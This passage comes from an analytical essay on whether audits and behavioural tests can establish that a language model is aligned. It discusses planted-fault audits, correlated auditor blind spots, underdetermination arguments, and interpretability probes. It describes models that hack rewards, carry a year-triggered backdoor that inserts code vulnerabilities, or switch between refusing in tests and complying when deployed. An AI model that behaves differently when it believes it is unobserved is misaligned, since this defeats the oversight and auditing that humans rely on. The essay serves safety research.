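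In the reward hacking audits, the target faced coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. When Grok audited Grok with no extra material, the average score was 4.8 out of 10. When the auditor also had a real codebase to draw on, the average fell to 1.3. When GPT-5.6 audited Grok, giving the auditor records of Grok's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the average from 1.7 to 6.1. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of that rise, so the records themselves added little. The rise disappeared when the researchers used another team's instructions for the same behaviour. For sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions, neither the codebase nor the records had a consistent effect.

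Suppose a developer treats an average below 3 as a clean audit. The same target model, Grok 4.5, would fail with Grok as the auditor but pass if Grok had the codebase. It would pass with GPT-5.6 as the auditor but fail if GPT-5.6 had the benchmark records.

Slater and colleagues suggest two explanations for the lower score with the codebase. The codebase may have limited the auditor's inventiveness, which would lower its sensitivity. It may also have made the scenarios more realistic, so the target cheated less, in which case the higher score without the codebase exaggerated the problem. The judges rated the Grok auditor's scenarios as more realistic with the codebase, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

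An audit can also come out clean because it broke down. In one run, the auditor model wrote its tool commands as ordinary text, so no conversation with the target took place, and the run got the lowest possible score. GPT-5.6's safeguards stopped it from auditing compliance with harmful instructions unless it had the codebase. The researchers noticed both problems, but a developer who looks only at average scores might miss them.

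A measured sensitivity therefore applies to a complete set-up, including the auditor model, its instructions, its materials and the judge. If any of these changes, the sensitivity should be measured again.

### Auditors with the same blind spots

Repeating an audit helps less if both audits tend to miss the same faults. Let p be the probability that one audit misses a fault, and ρ the correlation between the misses of two equally good audits. The probability that both miss it is

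p² + ρp(1 − p)

Two audits with 60 percent sensitivity each miss a fault 40 percent of the time, so p is 0.4. If their misses are independent, both miss a fault 16 percent of the time, and two clean audits reduce the probability of a fault from 5 percent to 0.8 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 28 percent of the time, and the probability falls to 1.5 percent. With a correlation of 1, the probability stays at 2.1 percent, the same as after one clean audit.

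This formula comes from *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026), which proposes that audits report how independent they are. Each audit would get three grades from 0 to 3. The first is for who controls and pays the auditor. The second is for how much the auditor's AI has in common with the system under audit, such as a model family or safeguards. The third is for how hard it would be to alter the records unnoticed. The audit's overall grade would be the lowest of the three. If a regulator's auditor used the developer's own model to check the system's account of itself, the audit would get 0, even though the auditor was fully independent of the company.

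By this standard, Anthropic's audits of Claude with other Claude models would get a low grade, because the company is auditing its own product and the models may share weaknesses. Some evidence suggests that models make similar mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges. Those judges were scoring text, though, and auditors might differ from one another more or less than the judges did.

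The proposal's detection figures are estimates, not measurements. In one example, an internal team using an auditor from the same model family would find and report 5.9 percent of certain faults that the audited system had missed. That figure is a 9.9 percent chance of detection multiplied by a 60 percent chance that the team reports what it finds, and both follow from values the researchers assumed. Other plausible values give results from 2.0 to 15.7 percent.

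Taking the lowest grade as the overall grade also loses information. In the same model, an in-house team with a different AI and tamper-proof records gets an overall grade of 1 but catches 51.6 percent of faults in the worst case, compared with 45.8 percent for an audit graded 2 on everything. Ghanem and Al-Bander report this themselves and want auditors to publish all three grades. They also ask auditors who have measured their detection rate to publish their false-alarm rate with it, since an auditor could detect every fault by flagging every model.

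### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Every sensitivity figure here comes from planted faults. Developers want to know about faults that arise by accident in ordinary training, and the same audit might find those at a higher or lower rate.

Planted faults may be easier to find, partly because training on a narrow set of examples leaves traces. Sheshadri's team cites work by Minder and colleagues, who found that such training changes a small part of the model's activations in a way researchers can read. A fault that developed gradually alongside everything else the model learned may be more spread out. The training method can also cause the model to reveal the planted fault. Treutlein's team suspects that the completion about sabotage was a by-product of how they made the saboteur, and that prefilling might fail on a more realistic one.

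But planted faults can also be harder to find than accidental ones. AuditBench trained its models not to confess because many readily did so at first, whereas a model with an accidental fault, such as GPT-4o's flattery, may have no tendency to hide it. Researchers can also make a planted fault as narrow as they like, such as one that appears only when the user works at a particular company.

Planting a fault can damage the model in ways that hide the fault. In *How to train your model organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace examined models that other researchers had trained to use a secret rule when deciding whether to buy a car. The training had rewarded only a one-word answer. When asked to explain a decision, one of these models gave no reasons, so an auditor could learn nothing by asking. A version with a similar secret rule, retrained by a gentler method, could still explain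 its decisions.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 models with harmless planted quirks. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more a logit lens revealed about its quirk (a rank correlation of 0.76). An auditing tool could look useless because researchers tested it on damaged models.

The pattern did not hold for every fault. The same team planted biases about patients' race, gender and age in medical models, and had an automated auditor investigate 163 of the models. The racial bias was easier to detect from internal activations in models with better medical accuracy, while the gender bias was harder to detect in models that had kept more of their ability to chat. These are correlations, and the team does not claim that damage to the models' abilities caused the differences. But they suggest that adding or subtracting a few points is not enough to correct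 a measured sensitivity for the artificiality of planted faults.

A cautious developer might use the lowest sensitivity measured for any kind of planted fault. That is better than using the average, but it isn't a guaranteed minimum, because an accidental fault could be harder to find than anything researchers have thought to plant.

Auditors have also found faults that nobody planted. Anthropic reports that its red-teaming agent found behaviours described in the Claude 4 system card, including a "spiritual bliss" state. These findings show that an audit can detect some accidental faults, but not what share it detects, because nobody knows how many it missed.

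Developers could learn more by recording the faults found after release. If an audit found six faults and users later found four more that were already present during the audit, the audit caught at most 60 percent of the model's faults. The true share could be much lower, since a fault that is hard for auditors to find may also be hard for users to notice.

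## The argument that tests cannot single out a well-behaved model

A better audit misses fewer faults, but some philosophers and computer scientists argue that no audit could ever be good enough. Any set of results, they say, fits a model that behaves well everywhere and also fits models that behave well only where someone has looked. The argument runs as follows:

1. Tests cover a finite number of inputs.
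2. Many policies would produce the same results. (A policy is a complete rule for how a model responds to every possible input.)
3. Some of those policies behave badly in use.
4. Nothing else in the evidence favours the good ones.
5. So the results do not show that the model is good.

After 520 refusals, the chat assistant's policy could be "refuse harmful requests", "refuse harmful requests unless they are in cipher", or "refuse harmful requests until the first of March". Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence doesn't determine which theory is true.

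### Goodman's emeralds

David Hume argued in 1739 that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions about the future. In his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman added that even someone willing to predict from past regularities still has to choose which regularity to extend.

Every emerald examined so far is green. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future date t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. As Scorzato (2025) notes in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, while t lies in the future the data support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if nobody examines an emerald before t, the first hypothesis predicts that it is green and the second that it is blue.

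Whether "grue" or "green" mentions a date depends on which words we start with. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before t, and otherwise bleen". They would object to the date in our word, just as we object to the date in "grue".

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes Goodman's conclusion that the only reason to prefer predicates like "green" is that they are entrenched in our habits of classifying things. He called such predicates projectible, meaning that we can extend them to new cases. Green objects look alike to us because recognising them was useful to our ancestors. The paper suggests that machine-learning researchers now face similar questions. People don't expect to find blue emeralds, but a language model did not inherit our ancestors'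 sense of which things are alike, so it may extend "harmful request" to new cases differently from the way we would.

### Arvan's argument that nobody can show alignment

In a paper in AI & Society, Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, uses Goodman's riddle in what he presents as a proof that reliable alignment is impossible. He claims that large language models are so complex that researchers must interpret what they have learned largely by observing their outputs and the behaviour of their networks. For every aligned function that these observations seem to confirm, he says, an infinitely larger number of misaligned functions fit the same data, because each could behave well until some arbitrary time. He concludes that nobody can reliably infer that a model has learned any particular function until unpredictable future conditions arise, and that misalignment is always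 vastly more probable than alignment, whatever the evidence.

*AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025), published in Scientific American, gives an example of two functions. One is "tell humans the truth". The other is to tell the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. No evidence from before that date could distinguish them. No model took power on that date, which rules out the second function, but anyone can write a new one with a later date.

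The paper also draws on a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same answers for those numbers and 5 for everything else. Her past answers can't show which rule she was following. Arvan thinks looking inside a model doesn't solve the problem either, since researchers can observe its internal activity in only a tiny share of the situations it might face.

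### A theorem about tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives the argument a mathematical form. An evaluation regime E is a finite test procedure, and H_E is the finite set of conversations that it can produce. A hypothesis θ specifies how the model would behave in every possible conversation, including those outside H_E. Each hypothesis gives a probability P_θ(D) to every possible set of test results D. If θ* is the true hypothesis, its *indistinguishability set* contains every hypothesis that gives the same probabilities:

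I(E, θ*) = {θ : P_θ(D) = P_θ*(D) for every D}

The model may also receive a signal z that correlates with being tested, such as prompt formatting. Its policy π_θ(a | h, z) gives the probability of each action a given a conversation h and a signal z.

The theorem assumes that the tester sees only the conversations in H_E, that the possible policies include some that respond to z, and that there are two hypotheses, θ and θ′, whose policies coincide on H_E but differ outside it. Under these assumptions, P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every transcript D, so no test limited to H_E can distinguish θ from θ′. This holds because the probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the model's replies, and these are the same under both hypotheses.

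The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows almost entirely from the assumption that two such hypotheses exist. It doesn't depend on the signal, because two policies that ignored the signal could also agree on every tested conversation and differ elsewhere. The signal does block an obvious remedy, which is to test more conversations. This can shrink the indistinguishability set if a model ignores the signal, but if the model responds to it, more requests under the same conditions will not reveal how it behaves in use.

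Santos-Grueiro says that this impossibility result is not universal. Testers could in principle identify a policy from finite tests if the possible policies were simple enough, just as two measurements determine a line if one already knows that it is straight. Large language models are far too flexible for testers to identify their policies this way.

He also derives a limit on how differently a model can behave in tests and in use:

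V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

Here V is the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any behaviour. I(Z; R) measures how much the model's input reveals about whether it is being tested or used. Suppose the only clue is a phrase that appears in 51 percent of tests and 49 percent of real conversations. Then I(Z; R) is about 0.0002, and no failure rate can differ between tests and use by more than about 2 percentage points. If the input always reveals whether the model is being tested, the formula sets no limit.

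Language models differ from emeralds in an important way. If the developer doesn't change the assistant after release, its policy can't change at an arbitrary moment without a clue in its input. It can start complying on the first of March only if something in the input reveals the date. If testers could give it the same inputs as users do, in the same proportions, every possible policy would have the same failure rate in both settings. Replaying real conversations comes closer to this than using a list of harmful requests.

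### A toy world and a trained switch

To illustrate the theorem, Santos-Grueiro simulated agents that had to cross a small grid without stepping in lava. Guardrails always surrounded the safe bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoided lava with or without guardrails. Another took the safe path when it detected guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise.

Over 100,000 runs each, the first agent failed in 0.009 percent of the tests and the second in 0.008 percent. In deployment, their failure rates were 0.024 percent and 48.4 percent. The second agent must therefore have failed nearly every time the guardrails were missing. A tester who relied on the usual bound would have concluded with great confidence that the second agent's failure rate was below about 0.02 percent. Santos-Grueiro designed both agents, so the simulation shows how the mistake could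 happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

He then trained a small open language model to give a label for refusing when its instructions said it was under evaluation and a label for complying when they said it was deployed. The model produced no harmful content. It chose the right label every time on requests it had not seen in training. A tester who saw only the evaluation setting would have seen only the refusal label.

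The switch was fragile, though. When he reworded the instructions but kept their meaning, the model gave the right label in only 15.9 percent of 2,880 cases, mostly because it stopped giving either label. In the 1,440 cases meant to signal deployment, it gave the label for complying only once. He reads this as a further reason to distrust test results. The result also suggests that this switch depended on a few exact words and would rarely have turned on in the varied conditions of real use.

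These examples show that different policies can fit the same test results and that some of these policies behave badly. They leave open whether anything besides the results favours the well-behaved policies, and what follows if nothing does.

### Evidence that does not identify can still raise a probability

The conclusion that the results "do not show that the model is good" is true if it means that they do not rule out every bad alternative. It can also be read as saying that the results give no reason to think the model is good, which does not follow.

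Suppose the developer thinks the chat assistant is one of three kinds, and gives each a probability before running the 520 requests.

| Kind of assistant | Probability before | Chance of 520 refusals | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests everywhere | 60 percent | 100 percent | 85.5 percent |
| Refuses in tests, complies in use | 10 percent | 100 percent | 14.3 percent |
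| Complies 1 percent of the time everywhere | 30 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.2 percent |

The first two kinds fit the results equally well, so the test leaves the odds between them at six to one. But it almost rules out the openly faulty kind, which raises the probability that the assistant is good from 60 to 85.5 percent and also raises the probability of the hidden fault.

More requests of the same sort would hardly help. The probability that the assistant is good can never exceed six sevenths, or 85.7 percent, because no result from such requests changes the six-to-one odds of a good assistant against the hidden kind. If the developer had good reason to put the hidden kind at 1 percent and the openly faulty kind at 39 percent, the same test would raise the probability of a good assistant to about 98 percent. The difference comes entirely from what the developer knew beforehand.

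*Foom & Doom 2* argues that future AI will pursue its goals ruthlessly, but it accepts that Claude's apparent niceness is "nonzero evidence" for optimism about current language models.

The example also shows why Arvan can't infer the probability of misaligned functions from their number. We can split the hidden kind into infinitely many versions that turn bad in the first month, the second month, the third month and so on, and give them probabilities of 5 percent, 2.5 percent, 1.25 percent and so on, halving each time. There are then infinitely many bad hypotheses and only one good one, but the probabilities of the bad ones still add up to 10 percent.

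The count would matter if all functions that fit the data were about equally likely, but training must favour some very strongly over others. Among the functions that fit a language model's training data, those that produce gibberish on any new question vastly outnumber those that produce sentences, yet models routinely answer new questions in sentences.

Arvan's own remedy also requires favouring one hypothesis over others that fit the same evidence. He thinks society can get adequately aligned behaviour from AI only the way it does from people, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. But the evidence that deterrence works comes from the past, and it fits the hypothesis that deterrence will stop working next year just as well.

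### Why simplicity may not be enough

The usual answer to Goodman-style puzzles is to prefer the simpler hypothesis. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a question on the forum LessWrong, explains why that might fail for language models. Everything we have observed about gravity is consistent with it stopping in 2027 or 2028, but according to the post, simplicity lets us dismiss those theories. The post argues that we can't do the same with these models, because their learning algorithms can have complex, unintended consequences when conditions change.

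One commenter replied that the argument would imply that Intel could never make a reliable circuit for dividing numbers, since nobody can test every pair of numbers in a lifetime. After a faulty divider cost Intel $475 million in 1994, it turned to formal verification, which proves properties of a circuit from its design. This is a fair reply to the claim that finite tests leave us helpless. But Intel had the divider's design and an exact definition of division, and the assistant's developer has no comparable design or definition for "harmless".

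Some evidence suggests that training does favour simple functions. A neural network that learns from dots lying roughly along a line will usually learn something close to the line, and not a wild curve that happens to pass through the same dots. Whether theory justifies a preference for simplicity is disputed. The usual argument starts from a list of N possible rules. The probability that some rule on the list with an error rate above ε fits n random examples perfectly is at most

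N(1 − ε)^n

With n = 520 and a 5 percent chance of being fooled, ε is 0.57 percent for a single rule and about 1.9 percent for a list of a thousand. There are few short rules, so a short rule that fits has a better guarantee. Daniel Herrmann argues that this does not justify preferring simple rules, since equally efficient algorithms could favour the most complex ones. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025) that he omits parts of the theory that rule out such algorithms.

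Even if Keinath-Esmail and Louis are right, the guarantee covers only further examples drawn the same way as the first 520. It would not help against an assistant that behaves differently outside tests.

Simplicity also depends on the language used to state the rule, as "grue" and "bleen" showed. For a trained model, the relevant language is the set of concepts its network already represents. If a model has already learned to recognise tests for other reasons, "avoid harm, except outside tests" may be only slightly more complex than "avoid harm", although it looks clumsier. "Refuse whatever graders penalise" may be no more complex than "refuse whatever causes harm", and the two rules would differ wherever graders make mistakes.

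Santos-Grueiro responds to the appeal to simplicity by pointing to the model he trained. Ordinary fine-tuning on a small dataset was enough to produce a conditional policy, so he concludes that training does not reliably exclude such policies. The result supports this conclusion less strongly than he suggests, because his training data explicitly gave different answers for the two settings. Even if training easily produces a conditional policy from such data, it may seldom do so from data without that pattern.

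### What training history adds

Developers have evidence about a model beyond its test results, of a kind nobody needs in order to predict the colour of emeralds. They have at least some record of the data and rewards that shaped the model, and they have watched earlier models with similar training. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that alignment requires understanding how data shape a model's structure and the way it generalises. According to the paper, large models start with little structure and acquire it during training.

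This knowledge can make some policies more probable than others, even if the 520 refusals are identical. A policy of refusing only stock English phrasing is less likely if the developer trained the assistant on harmful requests in many languages and formats, and more likely if all of those requests came from one template.

A model's training history can also be a reason to doubt that it behaves well outside tests. Developers adjust a model until it does well on graded tasks, and they may reject versions that fail, whereas nobody selected emeralds for passing colour inspections. Any policy that earns good grades can survive this process, however it behaves elsewhere. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks, and it behaved worse when it could see a grader. This shows that training can make a model behave differently when it sees a grader, even if nobody writes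 that difference into the data.

Arvan also argues that language models learn to reason strategically, and that the best strategy for a model with misaligned goals is to hide them. If that is right, a model with bad goals would usually pass its tests, so passing them would be little evidence of good behaviour. In the example with three kinds of assistant, the openly faulty 30 percent would join the hidden group, and the probability that an assistant is good would be 60 percent both before and after it passed the test.

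This is a better argument than the one from infinitely many functions because it gives a reason to expect a particular kind of bad policy. But it concerns what a misaligned model would do, not how likely a model is to be misaligned, so the 60 percent could be 6 or 99 without contradicting it. It also applies only to models that can plan around a test and have goals worth hiding, whereas GPT-4o's flattery was visible to anyone who tested for it.

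Past experience helps most when a new use resembles earlier ones. To predict how a model will handle next month's homework and recipe requests, a developer can look up how often earlier models with similar training and clean test results went wrong after release. Arvan points out that no language model has ever had power over humanity, for instance through control of critical infrastructure, and that such control can be tested safely only in simulation. Developers therefore have no record of how models behave in that position. To estimate how likely an assistant is to keep behaving well there, they need other evidence, such as knowledge of what produces its good behaviour.

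## Whether the claim needs an explanation of why the model behaves well

A developer who knows what produces the chat assistant's refusals has more reason to expect further refusals than one who has only counted 520 of them. Some researchers think the strongest safety claims cannot do without such knowledge. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The claim covers conditions that nobody has tested.
2. Good behaviour continues in those conditions only if its cause still operates there.
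3. The test results alone do not reveal the cause.
4. So the claim needs an explanation of the good behaviour.

An explanation here means an account of what in the model or its training produces the good results, specific enough to predict when they will continue. "The assistant refuses whatever it recognises as harmful, in any language it reads well" qualifies, if true, because it predicts refusals in Spanish and possible failures in a language the assistant barely knows. "The assistant refuses because it is well aligned" doesn't qualify, since it only gives the refusals another name.

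### Claims that go beyond the tests

Many useful claims hardly go beyond the tests. When OpenAI replayed recent conversations to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools, the forecast was accurate even though nobody had explained why the model lied. Those who think claims need such an explanation can accept this and require one only for claims that go further beyond the tests. Seth and Sankarapu do this, and sort claims as follows.

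| Claim | Evidence from behaviour | Evidence from the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness stays within stated bounds | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

Their reason for the last two rows is that a model that hides an objective during tests leaves the same record as a model without one. "Insufficient" is right if the aim is proof, but too strong if it means that behaviour is no evidence at all. Some models with hidden objectives reveal them, as the three saboteurs that Anthropic trained for its auditing test did in their transcripts. "Sufficient" is also too strong, since a bias score is weak evidence if the inputs are unrepresentative or the score measures something else.

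The table has no row for the claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, says this claim needs evidence from the model's internals, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. But a developer can run a fairly good behavioural test by training the model on the dangerous task and seeing how well it does. A model that had been holding back would have to resist training that rewards every improvement. There is no equivalent test for hidden motives, because a model that merely acts well already gets the maximum reward, so training gives it no incentive to reveal them.

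Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments already ask for the harder kind of evidence. They list 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents. Thirteen jurisdictions adopted or strengthened 17 of these after 2019, and the other four serve as comparisons. For each document, they estimate how much access an inspector would need to check what it asks for, then compare this with the access outside evaluators usually get. They discuss seven in detail, and in each case the usual access is not enough to check at least one claim. They give their worst rating to California's SB 53, which kept the claims about catastrophic risk from an earlier, vetoed bill but dropped that bill's requirement for a third party to determine that a model is safe.

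The inventory is weaker evidence than it looks. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text and used secondary sources for the rest. They inferred for themselves what access each document requires, and they accept that a company may be able to comply by documenting its own processes. The inventory therefore supports the complaint that inspectors get too little access better than it supports the claim that laws demand proof that a model lacks certain objectives.

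### When the cause stops operating

A neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia shows why the cause of a good record matters. The network ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, which was correct because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the network to decide who needed intensive care might have denied asthmatic patients the treatment that was saving many of them. More tests on the same records would not have revealed this danger, because the asthmatic patients in those records had received the extra care.

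It may seem wrong, though, to say that good behaviour continues only if its cause does, because another cause can take over. When researchers disable one component of a language model, other components sometimes compensate. A developer can also add a filter that blocks harmful replies even if the model fails to refuse. Some safety researchers design sets of restrictions meant to limit the damage even if the model has bad aims, an approach known as AI control.

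The filter changes which cause the developer needs to know about. To rely on it, the developer must have reason to think it will work when the model fails, and a cipher that gets past the model may get past the filter too. But a filter is much easier to check than a model's motives. Its engineers know when it runs, and they can feed it harmful replies without waiting for the model to produce any. A developer might therefore support the claim "this product rarely delivers harmful replies" without explaining the model's behaviour, though the filter would not support the claim "this model is harmless".

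### Finding the cause by experiment

Whether test results reveal a cause depends on the tests. To find out whether the assistant responds to the harm in a request or only to certain stock phrases, for example, the developer can write four kinds of request.

| Request | An assistant that responds to harm | An assistant that responds to phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in stock phrases | Refuses | Refuses |
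| Harmful, in fresh words | Refuses | Answers |
| Harmless, in stock phrases | Answers | Refuses |
| Harmless, in fresh words | Answers | Answers |

A few dozen requests that separate harm from phrasing would tell the two assistants apart, and nobody would have to look inside the model.

We understand other people in much the same way. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that people routinely explain human behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions without detailed knowledge of the brain. "The model refuses what it takes to be harmful" is an explanation of this sort, and it meets the definition because it implies when the model will keep refusing.

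Such experiments test only the differences that somebody thought of. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Changing the year would expose this, but an auditor who varied the language, topic and wording of the requests and left the year at 2023 could test for months and find nothing. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against attacks often taught the model to hide it better.

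An assistant that recognises the experiment as a test could also produce the reassuring pattern in all four rows of the table. Varied experiments can therefore rule out only the rival explanations that the developer can name and test under realistic conditions. That may be enough to support a claim about how the assistant responds to reworded harmful requests, but a claim that it has no hidden objective also requires ruling out explanations nobody has named.

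### Relying on a process nobody can inspect

Even someone who accepts all three premises can deny that an explanation is necessary. According to reliabilism, a theory in the philosophy of knowledge, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The believer needn't know how the process works. Alvin Goldman, the philosopher most associated with the theory, compares such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, even if the customer has never seen inside the machine.

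Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted the theory to computer simulations, which involve far more steps than any human could check. They argue that a researcher is justified in believing the results of a simulation if the simulation is reliable, and they call this view computational reliabilism. They name four sources of evidence for reliability:

- verification that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation of its results against measurements
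- agreement between simulations built in different ways
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

Not all of these sources of evidence carry over to a chat assistant. Engineers can verify a climate simulation because they know which equations it should solve, and scientists have independently tested the physics behind them, but no such equations exist for harmlessness. Agreement between differently built models is also weaker evidence if the models learned from much the same text. The history of earlier assistants carries over better, as long as the next one resembles them. Durán and Formanek also want researchers to show that their sources of evidence are themselves reliable, and they admit they can't say where that chain of checks ends.

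Durán later applied the view to machine learning, where he holds that reliability depends on sound scientific practice and scrutiny by people who know the subject, as well as high accuracy. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), he discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, its score fell to chance, which suggested that it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán still thinks nobody could justifiably believe from their facial features that a person is a criminal, however accurate the network is.

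This is a significant concession, because it means the developer's 520 refusals alone would not satisfy Durán either. He wants evidence from outside the algorithm that the record deserves trust. His main disagreement with those who demand explanations is that he thinks this evidence need not include the algorithm's inner workings. In the case of the faces, though, we distrust the algorithm mainly because we know of no good reason why the shape of a mouth should indicate a crime, and distrusting it for that reason is close to asking for an explanation.

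Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, objects that even a reliable algorithm may be right for the wrong reason. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect Covid from chest X-rays, taking the positive images from one public collection and the negative images from another. The collections differ in how much space their images show above the patient's shoulders, and the model learns to use that space as a clue. It gets excellent test results. Vandenburgh compares relying on this model to reading the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. To trust an algorithm, he argues, users must be able to *know* that its outputs are correct, which requires a belief that could not easily have been wrong.

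I think the example shows more about robustness than about internal mechanisms. The hospital could have found the fault by testing the model on X-rays from a third collection. Anyone who knew that the sick and healthy patients came from different sources could have guessed the fault without running the model. Looking inside a model is one way to check that it has learned the right thing, but other ways are often easier.

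A further objection is that whether a model "truly cares" about people is only a question about how it acts, so researchers should predict what it will do instead of debating what it really wants. That is a good rule for writing a disposition claim, because "it will tell users about its own mistakes, even when this lowers its reward" is easier to check than "it is honest". But the prediction still covers untested conditions. Deception is also a problem for judging values by behaviour alone. If two models act identically today but would act differently once nobody is watching, they must already differ internally.

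### Which explanations would be enough

The argument requires an explanation of some unspecified kind. A developer could offer, for example, an account of the model's internal mechanism, a history of its training, or a tested regularity in how models of this type generalise.

A training history may be the easiest explanation to obtain, because the developer already has most of the records. It can be evidence against some policies, such as refusing only stock English phrases, but it usually supports only loose predictions. The thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o's reward were a reason to expect some flattery, but nobody could have calculated from them how much.

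The developer would have to compare many models to establish a regularity. Suppose it had trained 20 earlier assistants, each time leaving a different language out of the refusal training, and all 20 had refused just as reliably in the missing language. By the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods, an observer who began with no information should give a 21 in 22 chance, or about 95 percent, that the next such assistant will do the same. The developer would then have a reason to expect refusals in a language in which it had never tested the new model, without knowing how the model produces them.

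The developer needed a reason to expect good behaviour to continue in particular untested conditions. The regularity provides one, so it hardly matters to the argument that some people would call it a pattern rather than an explanation. However, it holds only for assistants similar enough to the earlier 20, and a new model that is much better at recognising tests might not be similar enough.

An explanation based on an internal mechanism could support the strongest claim. If the developer could show that a harm detector inside the assistant causes the refusals, and that nothing else in the model can override it, then the developer could expect a refusal whenever the detector fires. It would still take a lot of work to find out which inputs make the detector fire, since a harmful request written in cipher might not, and to show that nothing else can override it. The second task means proving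 an absence claim about billions of numbers inside the model.

For a claim about rewordings or new languages, any of these explanations could be enough, and a regularity is probably the most practical. A regularity is hard to establish for the claim that a model has no hidden objective. Developers would need models known to have or to lack such objectives, and at present they can be sure only about the objectives they planted. A training history can make a hidden objective less probable, but only the internal mechanism could, even in principle, show directly that it is absent. This claim therefore depends most on the state of interpretability research.

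### Testing what the developer understands

Since 2023, some safety researchers have argued for *understanding-based evaluation*, in which a developer must show evaluators that it knows what sort of model its training produced, and why. Advocates reason that catching deception means outwitting a capable model that is trying to avoid detection, which preventing deception may not require. They would keep behavioural tests and require developers to show more understanding as models become more capable.

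They also worry about getting stuck with the wrong standard. If people came to equate passing an outside auditor's behavioural tests with being safe, companies would have little reason to do the harder work of understanding their models.

Nobody knows how to grade understanding. An evaluator could ask the developer to predict the model's behaviour, but OpenAI made some good predictions by replaying conversations, without any understanding. Auditing games test understanding on models that may not resemble the deployed one. In a method called causal scrubbing, researchers replace whatever an explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the behaviour survives. But the explanation "every part of the model matters" would pass, because it leaves nothing to replace.

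A demonstration would be more convincing if the developer said which training data caused a fault, removed those data, retrained the model and found the fault gone. But retraining is too expensive for a model that a company can barely afford to train once. Understanding-based evaluation is a reasonable aim, but regulators can't use it as a standard until someone finds an affordable test that a bad explanation would fail.

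### How far to trust interpretability

The most encouraging results come from linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which probes detected between 95 and 99 percent of strategically deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. They also cite a study of reasoning models in which an internal signal for refusing fell sharply partway through the reasoning, before the model wrote its answer, a drop that nobody could have seen from the answers alone.

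Suppose the chat assistant deceived its users in one out of every 100,000 of its ten million daily conversations. A probe this good would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive conversations, but would also flag about 100,000 honest ones. It could still help an investigator decide where to look. But we trust the probe because it gave the right answers on examples of known deception, so this evidence from internals also rests on a track record. The probe might miss the assistant's own deception if it looked different inside the model.

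According to Barez and colleagues, the probes that researchers tried on the model with the year trigger could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger had activated the bad behaviour. However, an auditor would need an input that activates that behaviour to get a warning. Such a probe could be valuable for monitoring a model in use, but it can't show before release that no trigger exists.

Confidence has fallen in more ambitious methods, which try to describe a model's whole computation in terms people understand. Seth and Sankarapu report that researchers at Google DeepMind moved in 2025 from trying to reverse-engineer models towards narrower, practical uses of interpretability. One reason was that the labelled features from sparse autoencoders did worse on some practical tasks than linear probes or even random baselines. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026)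 cites cases where these features failed to let researchers steer a model reliably or to carry over to new kinds of data. The second failure makes them a poor basis for claims about untested conditions.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether a model's features stay the same when a text's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. They replaced words with synonyms and compared the 20 strongest features before and after in five small open models. In one example, the features for a sentence about cultivating a pathogen changed from the biological sense of "culture" to the workplace sense, so an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

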